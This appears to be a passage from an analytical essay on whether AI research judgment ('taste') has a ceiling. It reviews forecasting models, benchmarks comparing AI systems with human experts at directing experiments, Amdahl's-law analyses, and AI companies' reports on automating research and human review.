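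According to Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, an overview of the institute's forecasts, constraints of this kind could delay a technological singularity even after automation produces millions of virtual researchers. Forecasters already allow for some of these constraints. In the AI Futures Model, having 100 times as many coders working in parallel achieves about as much as having the original number work ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that having 30 times as many researchers would speed up progress about threefold. But both models treat taste as a multiplier and don't include a minimum number of rounds that would limit its effect.

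Bottlenecks can therefore make judgment either more or less important. When experiments are scarce and directors choose them badly, better judgment is one of the few things that can speed up research. Once only a few unavoidable rounds of experiments remain in a project, better judgment can hardly speed it up. Most forecasters treat AI research as far from that point, which is plausible for small experiments on a single chip, but training runs that take three months are already closer to it.

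### Whether progress can sustain itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would speed up with no growth in hardware or human staff. Their condition is that

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to software efficiency > 1.

The second term, for example, is the percentage rise in research effort from a one per cent rise in capability. When only taste improves in the AI Futures equations, the return to research is 1/β and the product of the other two terms is m. The condition then becomes m/β > 1, the condition for a taste-only singularity.

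A ceiling on direction would affect forecasts through the second term. Once AI systems can no longer get better at choosing experiments, further gains in their general capability add less to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues name lack of taste as one reason human labour could become a bottleneck if AI agents can help with only some parts of research.

They also try to quantify the condition. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into one score, and calculate that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent to meet it. They estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that it has raised productivity by about 9 per cent per point since coding agents arrived. That is roughly 60 per cent of the required gain, so the loop doesn't yet sustain itself, but they see signs that it is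 getting stronger.

The 9 per cent is a rough estimate that mostly reflects help with execution, and engineers may overestimate how much current AI systems help them. The figure could rise quickly if AI systems became good at directing research. How the figure changes after AI systems match the best researchers matters more for the ceiling. If taste can't improve beyond that level, the figure could pass 15 per cent while the systems are catching up, then fall back below it.

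Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration of this kind a growth spurt. One cause they give is that some parts of an AI system are close to a natural limit. If the code that runs calculations on a chip is 50 per cent efficient, nobody can more than double its efficiency. Another is uneven progress. Suppose two parts of a system each use half of its computation, and AI research improves only one. Even if that part came to need no computation, the total would only halve. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a model run faster, and less where it takes many, as in designing a new architecture. Research direction may be uneven in the same way, with much room for improvement in choosing quick experiments and very little in choosing which architecture to pursue.

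Research can also speed up without becoming self-sustaining. In the simplest model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), raising the basic productivity of research speeds up progress without affecting whether improvements amplify one another. For example, a company that got research directors twice as good as its best people, but never any better, would progress faster at once but still slow down as ideas became harder to find. In the same model, growing difficulty can also end a period of self-amplification, even with no cap on taste.

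Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1. The paper's median estimate is 1.2, within a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and it puts the chance of acceleration after full automation at about 60 per cent. It bases r on past research by people, then adjusts it for scarce computing power and for AI systems becoming smarter.

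A ceiling would affect that second adjustment. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that Davidson, one of the researchers behind the estimate, doubles r to allow for more capable systems. If the median of 1.2 includes such a doubling, removing it would leave r at about 0.6, and progress would slow down instead of speeding up. A ceiling on taste wouldn't remove the whole adjustment, since smarter systems would still write better code and make fewer mistakes, but a reduction of just over a sixth would be enough to bring r below 1.

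### What a low ceiling would leave in place

A low ceiling would rule out the fastest forecasts but not rapid progress. METR, which measures AI capabilities, models progress without superhuman research taste in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The model still predicts that AI will do more than 99 per cent of AI research and development by 2035 if computing power and algorithms keep improving at current rates. Research output would then be 300 to 3,000 times as high, and software 1,000 to 100 million times as efficient. The predicted date of automation depends most on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how quickly automation spreads through the work.

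The prediction relies on hardware continuing to grow, which a singularity driven only by better research taste wouldn't need. If the ceiling is low, shortages of chips, electricity or money would slow progress much more, because better direction couldn't make up for them.

Even if AI could not direct research better than the best person, it could bring every team up to that person's level. In the AI Futures Model, a company's research taste is the average across its researchers, which is about 1.1 when the median is 1. Replacing them all with systems that match the best human would raise the average to 3.7, about 3.4 times as high. But the average may be the wrong measure. If the best few researchers set the direction for everyone else, as Oppenheimer did at Los Alamos in 1944, the company already has much of this gain.

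Forecasters have revised their dates more readily than their assumptions about headroom. In the first three months after publishing its model, AI Futures Project shortened its timelines in response to new evidence, and Kokotajlo brought forward his median date for full automation of coding from late 2029. The evidence was mainly about how fast AI systems are approaching human ability, and it has little bearing on how far they could exceed it. Until forecasters can rerun their models with measurements of research taste, the height of the ceiling will remain mostly an assumption. The ceiling also has little effect on the forecasts while people still direct the AI systems that do the work, because those people's own limits set the pace.

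## How AI systems compare with people at judging research

Forecasters long relied mostly on impressions to estimate how well AI systems choose experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) provided a measurement by having AI systems compete with human experts. Other researchers have tested narrower skills, such as guessing which of two ideas worked better. AI systems beat people in some of these tests and do little better than chance in others, partly because the tests use different criteria for the right answer.

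### Eight research problems

Each of the eight tasks is a small version of a problem in AI development, such as choosing training text or making a model resist hostile prompts. The system under test designs experiments for a separate coding system to run, and an attempt ends after 40 hours of work on one graphics processor or 120 hours of elapsed time. The tested system receives a score for every solution it tries, but Jaffe and Sherburn judge it on a second score, from data it never sees.

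The 24 experts directed the same coding system under the same limits. They had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read up on the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand and did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

Jaffe and Sherburn compare two attempts by measuring how much computing time each took to reach the weaker one's final score. The ratio of these times is the compute multiplier. They also compare final scores, on a scale where a deliberately naive solution gets 0. The best expert attempt at each task counts as 1 on both measures.

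| AI system | Compute multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 1.09 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did best, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.15 to 4.37 for its multiplier. The intervals for the next three systems all include 1, so those systems may be no better than the experts. The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and results often differ by orders of magnitude between them. Opus 5.5 refused one of the tasks, but leaving that task out of the whole comparison hardly changes its result.

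The comparison puts the AI systems at a disadvantage because it sets their average over six attempts against the best of about three human attempts. However, the winner's score is probably too high, because it is the highest of 20 noisy estimates. The AI systems also cost far less, with an attempt by Opus 5.5 averaging $282 and an expert's $9,123.

### Faster progress but steady final scores

The compute multiplier of the leading systems doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since then (95 per cent interval 1.7 to 5.0). Final scores have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, and Jaffe and Sherburn found no significant change in that rate.

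These two trends could describe the same improvement. Scores usually rise more slowly late in an attempt, so a small lead in score can mean a large lead in time. Suppose an expert's score rises from 0.85 to 1 between the 20th hour and the 40th. An AI system that stays 0.15 ahead will reach 1 at the 20th hour, in half the expert's time. Its multiplier is therefore 2, but its score at the 40th hour is only 15 per cent higher than the expert's.

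In the table, the final score rises by very roughly 0.15 each time the multiplier doubles. GPT-5.2 scored 0.48 more than GPT-4, a gain that took two and a half years, and Opus 5.5 added another 0.44 within ten months. Those two rates of growth are not very different as percentages, but if every fixed step in score doubles the multiplier, its growth will speed up.

If people were already close to the task ceiling on these problems, AI progress should have slowed as systems approached 1. The compute multiplier shows no sign of this. Final scores are less clear. The four best systems all finished between 1.09 and 1.14, which could be an early sign of flattening, but the uncertainty on each score is much larger than the differences between them. When Jaffe and Sherburn modified the set-up on six tasks to make Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, its final score on those tasks rose to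 1.29. They chose tasks whose best achievable score is far above what experts reach, but nobody knows how much of that gap any researcher could close in 40 hours of computing.

### How strong the human baseline is

The best of three attempts is a modest standard for human ability. In the AI Futures Model, each standard deviation of talent multiplies taste by about 1.5. The best of three random people is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24 above it. The best of 1,000 would then have about 2.6 times the taste of the best of three, which is slightly more than Opus 5.5's lead. This is only a rough guide, because the experts were not a random sample and luck affects any single attempt, but the best researcher in the world might still beat Opus 5.5. At the recent pace, AI systems would close that gap within a month.

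The experts were also new to their tasks and worked alone, for a median of 67 hours. A researcher with years of practice on one of these problems might do much better, and so might a team that pooled its ideas. Opus 5.5's lead is evidence that the task ceiling is above what a good expert can do in about two weeks, but the organisational ceiling remains untested.

Even the strongest systems were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was real. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied by chance and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time. AI systems could presumably learn the experts' habits, which would raise their scores further.

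To see how original the solutions were, Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system sort 540 of them into four classes. "Tuned" solutions follow a known recipe, "composed" ones combine known parts, "modified" ones change the structure of a part, and "invented" ones contain a part not found in the literature. None of the 540 was invented, and neither were any of the experts' solutions, of which 20 per cent were tuned, 72 per cent composed and 8 per cent modified. The contest therefore gives no evidence that people are more inventive than AI systems, but it was a poor test of this because nobody needed an invention to do well. If the most valuable research depends on inventions, doing better on these tasks is only weak evidence of being better at directing that research.

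For four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method and the scores from Opus 5.0, which then had to build its own measure of progress. Its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts never tried this version, so their results might have fallen as much. In every version, somebody else had already chosen the problem, and choosing the problem is perhaps the most important part of directing research.

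### How much anyone could predict

A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn gave several AI systems descriptions of 1,173 experiments from the contest, along with earlier results from the same attempts, and had them predict the scores. The better of two naive guesses, that the experiment would equal the best score so far, had an average error of 0.561, measured in units of the usual change from one score to the next. Chance keeps the average error from falling below an estimated 0.211, the task ceiling described earlier.

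Even a perfect forecaster could therefore remove at most 62 per cent of the naive guess's error. The true limit is probably lower, because the error floor includes random variation in training and scoring but not differences in how the coding system might implement the same description.

AI systems have closed about half of the gap between the cruder naive guess, that the last score would repeat, and the floor. Their latest error is about 0.41. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90 per cent of the gap by about October 2030. So the systems that now match or beat experts at designing these experiments still predict much less about them than is possible in principle. Jaffe and Sherburn report no human predictions, so people could be anywhere on this scale.

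### Measured results as the right answer

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, compared how well people and AI predict which of two methods will win on more benchmarks. They took pairs of methods that published papers had tested against each other and described each method without its results. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and let it look up older papers. It was right on 77 per cent of 1,585 newer pairs, but without the training it did no better than chance.

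Wen and colleagues gave 45 of the harder pairs to 25 experts on language models. Five experts judged each pair, and each spent about nine minutes on it. The trained system got 29 right, and the experts' majority vote got 22. Wen and colleagues also picked the best expert on each topic after seeing the results, and together those experts got 27 right. With only 45 pairs, the standard error of the difference between two scores is about ten percentage points if the scores are independent. The system led the majority vote by 15.5 points, so chance could have produced the lead.

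Choices between pairs can be converted into predictive validity. On bell-curve assumptions, a judge who picks the better of two random projects a fraction p of the time has a validity of

ρ = sin(π(p − ½)).

The best experts' accuracy of 60 per cent corresponds to a validity of 0.31, and the system's 64.4 per cent to 0.44. If those figures held for the laboratory head's 100 proposals, choosing ten with the system's validity instead of the experts' would raise her gain from 0.53 to 0.76 standard deviations. The conversion is rough because the pairs came from the same papers, and because Wen and colleagues left out ties.

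Training took the system from guessing to making useful forecasts, which fits the view that slow learning holds people back. The system was trained on 6,000 comparisons labelled with the answers. A laboratory head who sees 150 projects finish in a career would need 40 careers to learn from as many examples. Without a group of people who have practised on thousands of pairs, we can't tell how much of the system's lead comes from practice and how much from greater aptitude for the task.

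The system might also have learned to recognise the authors' favourite instead of judging the ideas, since authors usually publish comparisons that their own method wins. Wen and colleagues looked for shortcuts of this kind and found that accuracy depended little on which idea was newer. They also tested the system on 33 comparisons based on unpublished ideas, and it got 21 right, a score that random guessing would match or beat about one time in 12.

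A more recent study, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), used public leaderboards to determine which research ideas had done better. After training, small models predicted the better ideas at least as well as much larger ones. The training examples again seem to have mattered more than general ability, though the study covered only research on language processing.

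### Citations as the right answer

Citations exist for every field, so they allow much larger tests. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, built about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, one with many more citations than the other. They trained models to pick the more-cited paper from titles and abstracts. Their best model was right 82.7 per cent of the time, compared with 81.6 per cent for GPT-5.4, an ordinary commercial system. With 1,000 test pairs, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The trained model did equally well on papers from 2025, which were not in its training data.

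In an earlier test, in late 2025, AI systems ranked 38 papers on one technique for training language models by how quickly the papers had gathered citations. The rankings were nearly worthless. Tong and colleagues probably got a different result partly because they used pairs of papers chosen for a wide gap in citations. The 38 papers were harder to tell apart because they were all on the same subject and all had at least 20 citations.

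Neither result provides much evidence about a human ceiling. Tong and colleagues mainly compare their model with other AI systems, so it's unclear how well people would do. Abstracts also usually state what the researchers found, which a director choosing between proposals doesn't know yet, and judging the importance of a finished result is much easier than foreseeing it. And a model can predict citations by learning which subjects are fashionable, which may help a funder win attention without helping it find better research.

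### Agreement with researchers as the right answer

Judgments about AI safety research often can't be checked against a result, so Baig and colleagues checked them against researchers' preferences. An AI system wrote 135 research proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about, and treated that researcher's preference as the right answer.

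Other researchers would agree with these answers an estimated 77 per cent of the time. Fable 5, the best AI system, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and nearly all the others were close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. The margin of error for each system is about ten percentage points, so even Fable 5 may have been only slightly better than chance.

The AI systems seem to have scored low partly because they focused on how well each proposal answered its prompt, although the instructions said not to. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. This implies that it agreed on only about 23 per cent of the 18 pairs that shared a prompt, which is much worse than guessing. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, the systems' scores on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

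The human figure is uncertain too. Researchers agreed with each other just 53 per cent of the time before discussion or filtering. The 77 per cent figure covers only the pairs that remained after filtering, and it combines scores from different people. In a summary of their work, Baig and colleagues report 83 per cent agreement on the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals.

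Even a much higher score from an AI system would not show superhuman judgment, because the score measures agreement with a researcher who is sometimes wrong. Suppose that each researcher picks the better proposal 87 per cent of the time and that their mistakes are independent. Two researchers will then agree on about 77 per cent of pairs (0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77). A perfect judge would score 87 per cent, while a system that imitated the researcher who set the answers, mistakes included, could score 100 per cent.

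Tests that score an AI system by its agreement with researchers are even more misleading when the researchers share mistakes. If researchers pick the better of two proposals only 70 per cent of the time, but agree with each other on 77 per cent of pairs because they follow the same fashions, a perfect judge will score 70 per cent and appear worse than the people it outperforms. Such a test is useful to someone who wants an AI system to stand in for a human reviewer, but it can't measure how much better than people a judge could be.

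### Open-ended research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested more of what a research director does. For each of two unpublished papers, they gave Opus 4.8 the central question, six days, $3,000 for running the model, and graphics processors for experiments. The system had to choose its own hypotheses and data, decide what would settle the question, and write a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the system's papers as if for a leading conference. They rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

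The system did all the engineering, and its first ideas resembled the ones the original authors had started with. But it tested those ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data, and dropped its most ambitious aims within ten hours. It gave up on promising projects after one weak test, then kept working on an unpromising one, spending most of the remaining time on narrow negative findings. A separate AI reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of review, and the system mostly responded by adding caveats. It finished both projects with more than half of its $3,000 budget unspent.

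The same Opus 4.8 had a compute multiplier of 0.84 in Jaffe and Sherburn's contest, about level with the best expert attempts. A system can therefore be nearly as good as an expert at pursuing a fixed goal with a quick score without being nearly as good at deciding what a question needs. The comparison is imperfect, though, because people and machines had the same time and computing in the contest, while the original research for the two papers took months and used far more computing. No human researcher tried to answer the papers' questions in six days.

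The graders judged only two papers, and they knew that an AI system had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is near. That team includes Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue for a low ceiling. The criticisms don't seem to depend on those views, since the AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, although that system ran out of money in about two days. The newer systems that lead Jaffe and Sherburn's table might do better.

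These failures are evidence about the AI systems of mid-2026. They can't show that people are close to the best possible performance at this task, because a system can do worse than people whether or not much better performance is possible.

### Rerunning the forecasts

Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model to see how much it would change. They started from Kokotajlo's settings of August 2026, in which taste doubles for roughly every eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In their contest, the compute multiplier has doubled every 4.6 points since December 2025. Using that figure has a large effect:

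| Output of the model | Kokotajlo's settings | With the contest's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date of superintelligence | Mid-2030 | Late 2028 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast. It assumes that the trend will continue, that parts of taste that the contest doesn't test, such as choosing problems, improve just as fast, and that small tasks on one chip can be used to measure the rate of improvement in research at the largest AI companies. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who helped build the model, also supported the design of the contest.

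The assumption about the untested parts of taste looks especially weak given Opus 4.8's failures at open-ended research. If choosing problems improves more slowly than designing experiments, the rerun overstates the acceleration. But AI companies may not yet have trained their systems specifically for research taste, and progress could speed up if they do.

Projecting the trend forward also assumes that there is no ceiling nearby. At one doubling every three months, an AI system would have 1,000 times the best expert's taste in just over two years. Taken literally, this means it would match the expert's 40-hour result in less than two and a half minutes of computing, including the time to train and score a solution. Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per attempt, or one for every 1.7 hours of computing. If a system needed only one experiment of that length to match the best expert, its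 multiplier would be about 24. It could exceed that only by running shorter experiments.

The published multipliers can rise past this limit because Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest systems with Opus 5.0 and then convert the result into human terms. But a multiplier of 1,000 reached this way would no longer mean doing the expert's work in a thousandth of the time. Larger projects involve more experiments and so leave more to save, but the contest can't measure how much more.

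A second rerun adds research taste to the condition for self-sustaining progress given by Cunningham and colleagues, who had left taste for later work. A doubling every 4.6 points of capability makes experiment compute about 15 per cent more effective with each point (ln 2 / 4.6 = 0.151). If AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people, progress would then sustain itself whenever the return to researcher quality is above about 0.21. Cunningham and colleagues put this return between 0.15 and 0.3, so most of their range is above the threshold.

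That result depends heavily on removing people from the work. If a third of research spending still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of the range, and it doesn't sustain itself at all once experiments account for more than about 30 per cent of spending.

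## What happens when people direct research that AI carries out

Human cognitive limits matter most while AI carries out the research but people still choose the experiments and judge the results. The leading AI companies now work this way. When people did all the coding and ran every experiment by hand, a director who took an extra day to decide something delayed a project only slightly. If AI systems one day direct research as well, human limits will stop mattering.

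### Amdahl's law

Jones's point that slow tasks hold back a whole project is a case of Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed for computers in 1967. If directing takes a share d of a project's elapsed time, and AI makes everything else s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (d + (1 − d)/s).

Suppose one of the laboratory head's projects takes 100 hours, and she spends ten of them choosing experiments and interpreting results. AI does the other 90 hours of work 30 times as fast, in three hours. The project now takes 13 hours, which is 7.7 times as fast. Even if execution took no time, the ten hours of directing would remain, so the project could never go more than ten times as fast.

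The answer changes a good deal if the time for directing changes:

| What happens to directing | Hours directing | Hours executing | Speed-up | Limit if AI's work took no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 10 | 3 | 7.7 times | 10 times |
| Takes twice as long, because there are more results to interpret | 20 | 3 | 4.3 times | 5 times |
| AI does half of it, 30 times as fast | 5.2 | 3 | 12 times | 20 times |
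| AI does nine tenths of it, 30 times as fast | 1.3 | 3 | 23 times | 100 times |

Amdahl's law describes one project at a time, and the laboratory head has ten. If each needs a tenth of her working hours, she is already fully occupied. Faster execution would cut each project from 100 hours to 13, but she would still complete only ten projects in 100 hours. The benefit is that she could take the projects in turn and choose the fourth after seeing the results of the first three.

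Having AI carry out research also gives people more ideas to choose from. Anthropic reports that its staff, working with AI, now come up with far more ideas than the company can pursue. In the earlier example, a funder with a validity of 0.3 gains from having 1,000 proposals instead of 100. But if she has to read ten times as many proposals in the same two weeks, she will read them less carefully. If that lowers her validity below about 0.23, she does worse than she did with 100.

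The forum post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* used Amdahl's law to argue against Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast. For research to speed up 2,000-fold, work that AI can't accelerate must take up less than one hour in every 2,000, or about one hour per working year. The post's author later accepted in the comments that the objection rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the forecast's milestones, which assume that AI does essentially everything researchers now do. The law is therefore a strong objection to a forecast of very fast progress only if the forecast assumes that people still make the decisions.

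### Fourie's model of a laboratory

Fourie works out what would happen to a laboratory if execution became cheap and its leader's judgment stayed the same. The leader has a fixed amount of attention and divides it among projects in proportion to the execution in each. Then

output = judgment^(1−β) × execution^β,

where β lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much output depends on execution. As AI takes over more tasks, execution gets cheaper and the leader buys more of it. But people also do a smaller share of each project, so the number of staff can rise or fall.

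The next table uses Fourie's benchmark settings, in which β is 0.6 and AI does a task for a tenth of what a person costs. Every figure is a multiple of its value without AI.

| Share of execution tasks that AI does | Execution | Output | Staff, apart from the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 24 | 6.7 | 4.8 |
| 93% | 93 | 15 | 6.5 |
| 99% | 255 | 28 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 316 | 32 | 0 |

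If AI can eventually do every task, staff numbers peak when it does about 93 per cent of them, then collapse until one researcher is left directing machines. If a fifth of the tasks will always need a person, as may be true of work with cells or animals, staff numbers rise to 4.8 times their original level and stay there. At these settings, staff numbers eventually fall only in fields where people remain necessary for less than 7.4 per cent of the tasks.

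The growth in staff depends on the laboratory raising as much money as it can profitably use. In the last row, it spends 32 times as much on execution as it did without AI. A laboratory with a fixed grant would buy only ten times as much execution and produce about four times as much, and its staff would shrink from the start. Most academic laboratories are probably closer to the fixed-grant case.

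Unlike Amdahl's law, Fourie's model has no maximum speed-up, because it assumes that extra execution can always make up for some of the leader's missing attention. That assumption is realistic when the leader can run all 32 combinations of five factors instead of guessing which one matters. It is less realistic when somebody has to decide what a surprising result means before anyone can choose the next experiment.

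Fourie dates the peak by converting METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that AI can complete into the share of research tasks it can do. For a field in which AI can do all the execution, the median date is early 2027 if researchers adopt AI as soon as it is capable, and mid-2028 with a realistic delay. If adoption levels off somewhere between 80 and 100 per cent, staff numbers start to fall in only half of the simulations. The conversion is the weakest step, since success at software tasks may be a poor guide to how much of a mathematician's work AI can do.

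Fourie also tracked 2,279 heads of research groups across 36,186 preprints and found no detectable effect of AI on the number of authors through December 2025. The model predicts almost no effect that early, because researchers began using coding agents widely only in late 2025. Papers written up to the end of 2029 in algebra and number theory and in theoretical computer science, where team sizes should peak first, will provide a better test.

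None of this tests whether human judgment has a ceiling, because the leader's judgment is fixed in the model. Fourie adds that judgment could even decline if junior researchers learn it by carrying out the work that AI takes over.

### What AI companies report about their own work

The best-known measures of how much research AI has taken over come from the companies that sell it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announces that the company has built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

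By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, but the agents still needed a lot of help. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This measure counts a one-line correction the same as an hour of help, so it can't show how much human time the agents saved.

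OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using a classification from Epoch AI. High-level planning made up a minimal share. That fits the company's statement that people still set direction, but it is weak evidence, because a one-sentence decision may redirect a whole team and lead to thousands of lines of code.

Anthropic uses another measure from the same research institute. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a scale that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal records, and put 26 per cent of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It found no work at AL5.

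"Leads" could easily mislead a reader here. An AI system that finishes most of a task someone else chose is executing, in the sense used for the laboratory head. Directing would mean identifying the problem and deciding what work to do, which Anthropic reserves for AL5. The 26 per cent is therefore compatible with people making nearly all of the important choices.

One of Anthropic's own projects divided the work in the same way. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and AI agents looked for ways for a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000, and designed every experiment themselves. However, their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Directing the agents took little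 human time, partly because they could see from the score whether each idea had worked.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's work are smaller when they measure something closer to actual progress. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a poll of 130 research staff that March, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much as without AI. Anthropic thinks both figures are too high. METR examined the company's internal data from August to October. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI and did not think growth in computing power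 explained it.

Amdahl's law predicts a pattern like this. If coding became eight times as fast and nothing else changed, an overall speed-up of 1.9 times would mean coding had originally taken 54 per cent of the time. The calculation is only illustrative, because the figures have different starting dates and lines of code are a poor measure of useful work. It also can't show whether the remaining delay comes from people or from waiting for experiments.

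METR's estimate is the most independent figure available, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the improvement. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions. He noted METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own, in a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

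A later Anthropic report gives a more direct sign of pressure on people. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the report found that AI agents spend around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. If all of that were lost time, infinitely fast agents would shorten a session by only a fifth, while people who replied twice as quickly would shorten it by two fifths. But an agent may be waiting because its user has gone home or is busy with other agents, and an idle agent costs very little. A stronger sign of this pressure is that the share of sessions that people spent on setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 per cent in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026.

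### Whether human review becomes the constraint

Code review is the easiest part of directing to measure. A colleague normally reads a programmer's changes before they go into a shared program. Programmers submit each set of changes as a "pull request", so researchers can count how many pull requests a company produces and how many of them somebody reads. Anthropic reports that human review has already become a bottleneck there.

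*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports on a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers' output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI, kept rising with practice, and had nearly doubled by the tenth month. Longer working hours are probably not the main reason, since extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase.

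Each reviewer's load also doubled, but output kept rising because the company changed how it reviewed pull requests. Automated reviewers soon covered more of them than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Reviewers' time was therefore not a hard limit on output, and the company reached its target partly by giving each change less human attention.

This seems to have done no measurable harm. Developers reversed changes and made later fixes at about the same rates as before. Perhaps much of the earlier human review had added little, or the automated reviewers were good enough. Some harms might also take longer to appear, such as nobody understanding how the code works. The size of the effect is uncertain because he and his colleagues studied only one company, which was enthusiastic about AI and had set a public target for what they measured, and because its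 developers chose when to start using AI.

The result matters for research because it shows that a shortage of attention doesn't have to slow work down. People can keep up with more work by looking at it less closely, and then the limit won't be visible in output figures. In software, people often discover a bad change when something breaks. But a research group that accepts a false result may build on it for a year before anyone notices, and one that drops a good idea too early may never learn that the idea was good.

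Open-source AI projects show a similar but weaker pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations. Throughout the period, someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. The clearest drop was among "fleet operators", whose review rate was already unusually low before coding agents arrived, at about 50 per cent, and later fell below 30 per cent.

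At a large enough scale, people can look at only a tiny sample of the work. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its main internal platform in August, according to Mint. One of its monitoring systems flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated checks and passes about 50 of them to people. This is the kind of delegation Garicano described, and it has the same weakness, because cases that the lower level misjudges never reach the top. These checks are for safety, but a director who relied on AI to pick the interesting results from thousands of experiments would depend on its judgment in the same way.

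### Human direction or computing power

In the Forethought interviews on what would hold AI research back if labour were no longer scarce, which took place in March 2024, the five researchers imagined that 30 digital copies replaced each employee, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast. Computing power would keep growing at its usual rate. Their estimates differed widely:

| Researcher | Overall speed of progress | Effect of better-designed experiments | Effect of better allocation of people and computing |
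|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 2.5 times | 15% faster | 20% faster |
| 2 | 3.3 times | Less than removing all bugs | About the same as removing all bugs |
| 3 | 20 times | 2 to 4 times faster | 10 to 100 times faster |
| 4 | 2.5 to 3.3 times | 2 to 5 times faster | Very little |
| 5 | 5 to 10 times | 10 to 15% faster | 5% faster |

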